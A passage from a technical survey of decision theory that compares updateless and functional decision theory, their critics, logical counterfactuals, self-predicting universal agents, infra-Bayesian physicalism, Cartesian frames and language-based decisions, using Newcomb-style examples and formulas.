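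Another item on Dai's list suggests that an agent might do better without UDT. Suppose 90 per cent of a large population use UDT and 10 per cent use causal decision theory, and nobody can tell which is which. They meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma once, with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. Because the UDT agents all decide alike, each expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate. A causal decision theorist defects and expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Dai argued that this agent seems to have good reason not to adopt UDT, and to avoid becoming correlated with agents that use it.

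Not everyone shared Dai's pessimism. One commenter argued that you always benefit when others wrongly believe you are correlated with them, so the example is no special problem for UDT. Another thought that progress in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that works with sets of probability distributions, supported the intuitions behind UDT, if not its old formal versions. Dai still considered most of his problems far from solved. A third commenter reported that he and Demski had spent several months trying to formalise logical updatelessness with logical inductors, and had run into two problems from Dai's list, the trouble with conditionals and commitment races. In March 2024, a planned ten-part series on the theory began on LessWrong under the name UDT1.01.

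## Hypotheses that leave the agent's behaviour open

A world program determines what the agent does because it contains the agent's code. An agent could instead use hypotheses that leave this open and describe only how the rest of the world varies with its decision. The simplest example is a program with an open slot, but someone has to know which part of the program the slot should replace. Other proposals try to do the same with graphs, uncertainty about the agent's own code, or sets of probability distributions.

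### A node for the decision function

Causal decision theory can evaluate an action by setting its node in a graph of causes. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, keep this method but set a different node. Their graph includes the outputs of mathematical functions as well as physical events, and one node, F, stands for the output of the agent's own decision rule. If P is the agent's probability distribution, G the graph, x what the agent has observed and V the utility, the rule is

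$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[V\mid \mathrm{do}(F=a)\big]$$

Here do(F = a) means setting F to a and working out the effects. F is the output of the rule on P, G and x, and P and G themselves include F. This isn't circular, because the agent only needs a name for its output, and it can have one before it knows the value, just as we can write "17 × 23" before multiplying.

Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor whose program differs from the agent's but is right 99 per cent of the time. In the graph, one arrow runs from F to the agent's act and another from F to the prediction. A separate random node determines whether the prediction is accurate. Setting F to "one box" makes the opaque box full with probability 0.99, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it full with probability 0.01:

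$$\text{one box: } 0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000$$

$$\text{both: } 0.99\times 1{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000=11{,}000$$

The agent takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators of different designs on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, they give the same answer to the same sum, even though neither affects the other.

The calculation does not use the agent's probability that F is "one box", so an agent certain of its own output can still evaluate both options. Conditioning on an output with probability zero would instead give 0/0.

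But the answer depends on the arrow from F to the prediction. If we draw the predictor's program as a separate node with no arrow from F, setting F makes no difference to the opaque box, so taking both boxes looks better. We can't tell from a long record of accurate predictions which graph is right, because a common cause could produce the same record. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory requires someone to supply the graph, and they describe working out such dependencies from observation as perhaps its largest open problem.

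They also considered having the agent imagine that it used a different function, which involves no contradiction. But in Newcomb's problem, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts its real function predicts the replacement instead, so it would need the same dependencies as before.

Soares and Fallenstein explained why this graph is harder to draw than a graph of causes. It requires a way to recognise the agent's algorithm in other physical systems, even if somebody has written it in a foreign programming language or disguised it. Finding exact copies isn't enough either. They imagine a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the same payoffs as in their dilemma between identical agents, a graph with the right arrow gives

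$$\text{cooperate: } 0.8\times 2+0.2\times 0=1.6\qquad \text{defect: } 0.8\times 1+0.2\times 3=1.4$$

Without the arrow, the agent would defect. Soares and Fallenstein also did not know how a change in one algorithm's output should affect algorithms that correlate with it but never refer to it.

### What counts as the same function

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there may be no right graph to find. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign marks negative numbers there too, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer ours gives. If it marks positive numbers there, the foreign calculator runs the same algorithm as ours in a different notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm they run depends on how we interpret their outputs.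 Whether a predictor has run your algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, would then also depend on interpretation.

We could still draw the graph if the minus signs were the only problem. To apply FDT, we need to know how one output depends on another, and a known reversal is as useful as a copy. An opponent who always did the opposite of the agent would still get an arrow from F. But MacAskill expects the problem to arise again for dependence in general. On most accounts of computation, a process runs a program if we can match its physical states to the program's states, and we can usually match them to the states of many different programs. If something in the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, setting F would change the economy too.

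Abram Demski, who commented on a draft, agreed that a good account of computation must avoid this result, and that the lack of one is a serious obstacle. He thinks we need such an account anyway, for instance to say which physical systems are suffering, if suffering depends on which computations occur. He also suggested treating the dependencies as subjective, like a Bayesian's prior. This would give the agent a graph to calculate with, but we could no longer say that an agent with a strange graph was mistaken, just as we couldn't for an agent with a strange M.

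Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill's example is a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would probably treat this as mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested that FDT's supporters could accept that verdict, but MacAskill replied that the case for taking one box had never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. He also pointed out that we could turn a mere correlation into a predictor by small steps, and that FDT's advice would have to switch at some point. Demski was less worried, because the advice of any theory that maximises expected utility switches when one option's value passes another's.

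MacAskill's example "Bomb" raises a different problem. Taking the left box means burning to death, because it contains a bomb. Taking the right box costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who was wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right. She left a note saying that she did predict this, so the bomb is in the left box. Under FDT, you should take the left box anyway. FDT uses an observation to choose which node to set, so the bomb you can see is still downstream of your decision function's output. MacAskill thinks this violates the obvious principle that you should choose the best option if you know exactly what each one will bring.

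Demski replied that we should judge the choice by the prior that generated the problem. By that prior, a policy of taking the left box even when you see a bomb means burning with probability 10⁻²⁴, while taking the right means paying $100 nearly every time. The first policy is better unless you would pay more than 10²⁶ dollars to avoid burning. Another commenter noted that MacAskill hadn't specified what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb and you see one, you know you are in the rare case where the predictor made a mistake, and UDT also takes the right box.

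Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that they never explain how to suppose that a function has an output it doesn't have. For example, FDT might actually output B on one problem and B′ on another. If supposing that it outputs A on the first problem also changes its output on the second, the agent might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

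Schwarz adds that the revised probabilities may be incoherent because, like M, they would have to give weight to an output that the axioms of arithmetic rule out. A small graph avoids this because it has no nodes for the axioms, but then the agent can't use the graph to work out what else would follow from the supposition.

His example "Procreation" also shows how much can depend on F. You are deciding whether to have children, and having them would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and used FDT. Setting F to "don't have children" therefore makes it likely that you were never born. You would rather be miserable than not exist, so under FDT you should have children.

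Defenders of FDT have kept its central assumption. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares still assume that implementations of the same mathematical function have identical results, even under counterfactual suppositions, for logical rather than causal reasons. The complaint that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations has also persisted, and a critic repeated it in June 2026 in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*.

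### Letting the code vary

Schwarz wondered why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could suppose that it is the kind of agent who would choose A, which is an ordinary possibility. Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Just as "the tallest player on the team" can mean a particular person or whoever happens to be tallest, "the agent's decision algorithm" can mean the function the agent actually uses or whichever function it might use. The agent could have used a different function, even though no particular function can have a different output.

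Kocurek thinks the second reading gives the advice supporters of FDT want in Newcomb's problem, and that it suits most people, because we don't know what our decision algorithms are. The impossible suppositions return only if the agent is certain which function it uses and would keep using that function whatever it outputs. A human might become this certain after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. Kocurek thinks the assumption is more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code.

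Jessica Taylor argued in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) that the code can vary even for an agent that has read it. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it simulates A with the same observations and finds that A returns X. The robot wants to say it could have taken Y, but a world where A returns Y on those observations is contradictory. Taylor answers that a robot with a policy of taking Y on reading "A" would have had different code, say B, and so would have read "B". The robot was wrong to hold fixed what it had read.

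A hypothesis of this kind therefore has to specify, for each policy, which source code the agent would have and what world it would be in. Before choosing a policy, the agent must be uncertain which code it has, and must treat reading its code as another observation the policy responds to. It must also be uncertain about whatever would have made the code different, such as what its programmers did, and ultimately about the initial conditions, the laws of physics or some random event. It doesn't have to be uncertain about what any particular code would do. Taylor wanted the agent to be updateless about observations but to update on logical facts.

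This removes the contradiction but doesn't by itself give UDT an objective. Suppose the list contains two world programs with a weight of one half each. They are both Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs a copy of the agent, but the agent in P₁ takes one box and the agent in P₂ takes both. The usual sum over the list is

$$0.5\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.5\times 1{,}000=500{,}500$$

for every policy, because both programs run as they run. We get 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both only if we evaluate each policy by the programs where the agent has that policy. So we have to add a rule that takes us from a policy to the worlds that count for it.

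One such rule averages over all the worlds where the agent has the policy, using their prior weights. This brings the theory close to evidential decision theory, and Taylor expected the two to share a lot. In a discussion with her, Demski argued that these worlds may be too unlike ours. Suppose an agent has repeatedly found that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. An agent that would still go right has unusual code, and the most plausible worlds containing such code may be ones where this choice rarely comes up and going right probably yields 100. The real agent might then go right because of the payoff in those worlds.

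Demski also worried that the agent would never learn. For each number N, imagine a version of the agent whose code contains an exception that makes it go right after N turns if it has gone right at most 1/N of the time. If a tenth of the worlds with such exceptions are unusually rewarding, we can expect to find one by about N = 10. Going right then looks attractive whenever the agent has gone left more than about 90 per cent of the time. Demski admitted that he was speculating about how such an agent would reason. Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are stranger still. If an agent that seemed to maximise some utility chose the worse option, it would be easier to believe that it was maximising something else than that a perfect maximiser had chosen badly.

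We could also change as little of the code as possible. A commenter proposed using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals to replace A with a program A′ that differs from A only in returning Y in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her idea, but pointed out that the process that produced the code would also have to differ in some way. If we ignore that and insert A′ into the world program, we still have to choose the blanks, because we must decide whether to replace the predictor's copy of A too.

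### Universal agents that predict themselves

AIXI, the ideal reinforcement learner that Slepnev was discussing when he quoted his email, uses hypotheses that leave a slot for the agent's actions. Each hypothesis is an environment that takes those actions as input and returns what the agent perceives next, so it doesn't predict the actions. Researchers have recently studied universal agents without this slot. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, 2025) examines a variant of AIXI that treats its actions and perceptions as a single sequence drawn from a universal distribution. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) also predict their own actions along with what they will perceive.

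Each hypothesis covers the agent's behaviour, but the mixture of hypotheses leaves it open. A universal distribution gives every finite sequence a positive probability, so the agent can condition on any action, including one it won't take. Conditioning moves weight towards programs that predict the action, so one player's choice can be evidence about another player with similar code. It doesn't change how any program runs. Meulemans and colleagues argue that self-prediction allows forms of cooperation that agents separate from their environment can't achieve.

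Demski's worry applies here too. If the agent has always gone left, conditioning on going right gives most of the weight to programs that predict an exception at exactly this point. Their next predictions may have little to do with what would happen if the agent went right. Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove the commonly alleged failures of AIXI as theorems, and found that some of them occur in their variant.

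### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) lets the agent know its code and leaves the code's output open. In a simplified form, the theory uses three objects:

- Γ, the set of all ways of assigning outputs to programs. Exactly one assignment is correct, but the agent doesn't know which.
- Φ, the set of possible physical states.
- Θ, a hypothesis, which is a set of probability distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is an assignment from Γ and x is a state from Φ.

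An agent that uses a set of distributions doesn't have to assign a probability to something it knows nothing about. It can include every distribution that might be right and prepare for the worst one.

The agent's program S is one of the programs that y covers, so its policy is a fact about y. To evaluate a policy π, we keep only the distributions in Θ that are certain that S implements π. Call this smaller set Θ_π. If U is the utility, the agent chooses

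$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta\in\Theta_\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[U(y,x)\big]$$

Kosoy's own version minimises the worst expected loss, which is equivalent, and lets a distribution's total weight be less than one.

In Newcomb's problem, let R be the predictor's program, which somebody else wrote. The opaque box is full if R returns "one box". The worst expected payoffs depend on what Θ assumes about R:

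| Assumption about R | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| R returns whatever S returns | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| R matches S with probability at least 0.9 | 900,000 | 1,000 |
| None | 0 | 1,000 |

The agent takes one box under the first two assumptions and both boxes under the third. It needs a belief that links R to S, but not a marked place for the predictor.

If there are finitely many programs, states and policies, the maximum exists as long as Θ is closed, meaning that it includes its limit points, and no Θ_π is empty. The second condition leaves the agent's behaviour open. If Θ contained only distributions in which S returns "one box", Θ_π would be empty for "both boxes", and the minimum over it would be undefined. The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to put no restriction on y and specify only how the physical state depends on it. But that also removes the link between R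 and S, so the agent takes both boxes. Θ therefore has to include the link without fixing the output of S, although an agent that knew enough mathematics could work out both. With infinitely many policies, we also need some form of continuity, as we did for the open slot.

The full theory also specifies which programs a physical state is running, the question that worried MacAskill. Roughly, a program counts as running if the physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. Hypotheses in Θ already pair physical states with assignments of outputs, so we can apply this test without interpreting symbols. The agent's utility then depends only on the programs' outputs and on which programs are running, not directly on the physical state. However, the theory works only for utility functions that never go down when more programs run, so an agent of this kind can't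 simply want a certain computation not to happen, even if it simulates somebody suffering.

### Dividing the world into agent and environment

A hypothesis that leaves the agent's behaviour open must separate what the agent chooses from everything else. Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames (2020) shows how many ways there are to do this. A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world in W to every pair:

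$$A\times E\rightarrow W$$

We can write a frame as a table, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's options as columns. For Newcomb's problem, let W contain the four combinations of a full or empty opaque box with taking one box or both. The causal decision theorist uses this frame:

| | Full | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box | full, takes one | empty, takes one |
| Both boxes | full, takes both | empty, takes both |

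A frame for an agent with a perfect predictor has a single column:

| | The predictor is right |
|---|---|
| One box | full, takes one |
| Both boxes | empty, takes both |

Garrabrant says that an agent can ensure something if some row makes it true in every column, and can prevent it if some row makes it false in every column. The agent controls whatever it can both ensure and prevent. In the first frame, the agent controls how many boxes it takes but not whether the opaque box is full. In the second, it controls both. If we swap the rows and columns of the first frame, the predictor becomes the agent and controls whether the opaque box is full.

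W is the same every time, and it doesn't determine who the agent is or what it controls, so we have to supply the frame as well. But a frame can't add worlds to W. For a constant program whose run we already know, W has only one member, so every cell of every table contains that world and no agent controls anything.

Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based decisions*, start from descriptions of actions instead of a division of the world. They write do(φ) for the action of making a statement φ true. A policymaker, for example, might consider raising the minimum wage to $15. Everyone agrees that this would make the minimum wage $15, but not about whether businesses would close or employers would replace workers with machines. The description leaves these effects open, so Bjorndahl and Halpern add a selection function c. Given the current state ω and the statement φ, it picks the state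 closest to ω in which φ is true. If p gives the probability of each state and u its utility, the value of the action is

$$\sum_{\omega}p(\omega)\,u\big(c(\omega,\varphi)\big)$$

Suppose you are certain that you are about to take both boxes and that the opaque box is empty. Making "I take one box" true must change what you do, but c can either leave the opaque box empty or fill it. If c leaves it empty, taking one box is worth $0, which is less than the $1,000 you would get by taking both. If c fills it, taking one box is worth $1,000,000. Causal and functional decision theorists can therefore agree on every probability and utility and still disagree about c.

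Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that if an agent's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms, then there are some p, u and c for which the agent acts as if it were maximising this sum. The theorem doesn't require anyone to choose c in advance. We can use it to interpret an agent that already has preferences about taking one box or two, but an agent still working out which to prefer has to get c from somewhere else.

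They also exclude actions that would make a contradiction true, so do(φ) makes sense only if φ is true in some state. Their simple language can't describe the code of S, so "S returns 'both boxes'" can be a basic statement, and it is true in some states whatever S computes. If S returns "one box", a richer language that included the code and the rules for running it would rule out those states, and "make S return 'both boxes'" would no longer describe an action.
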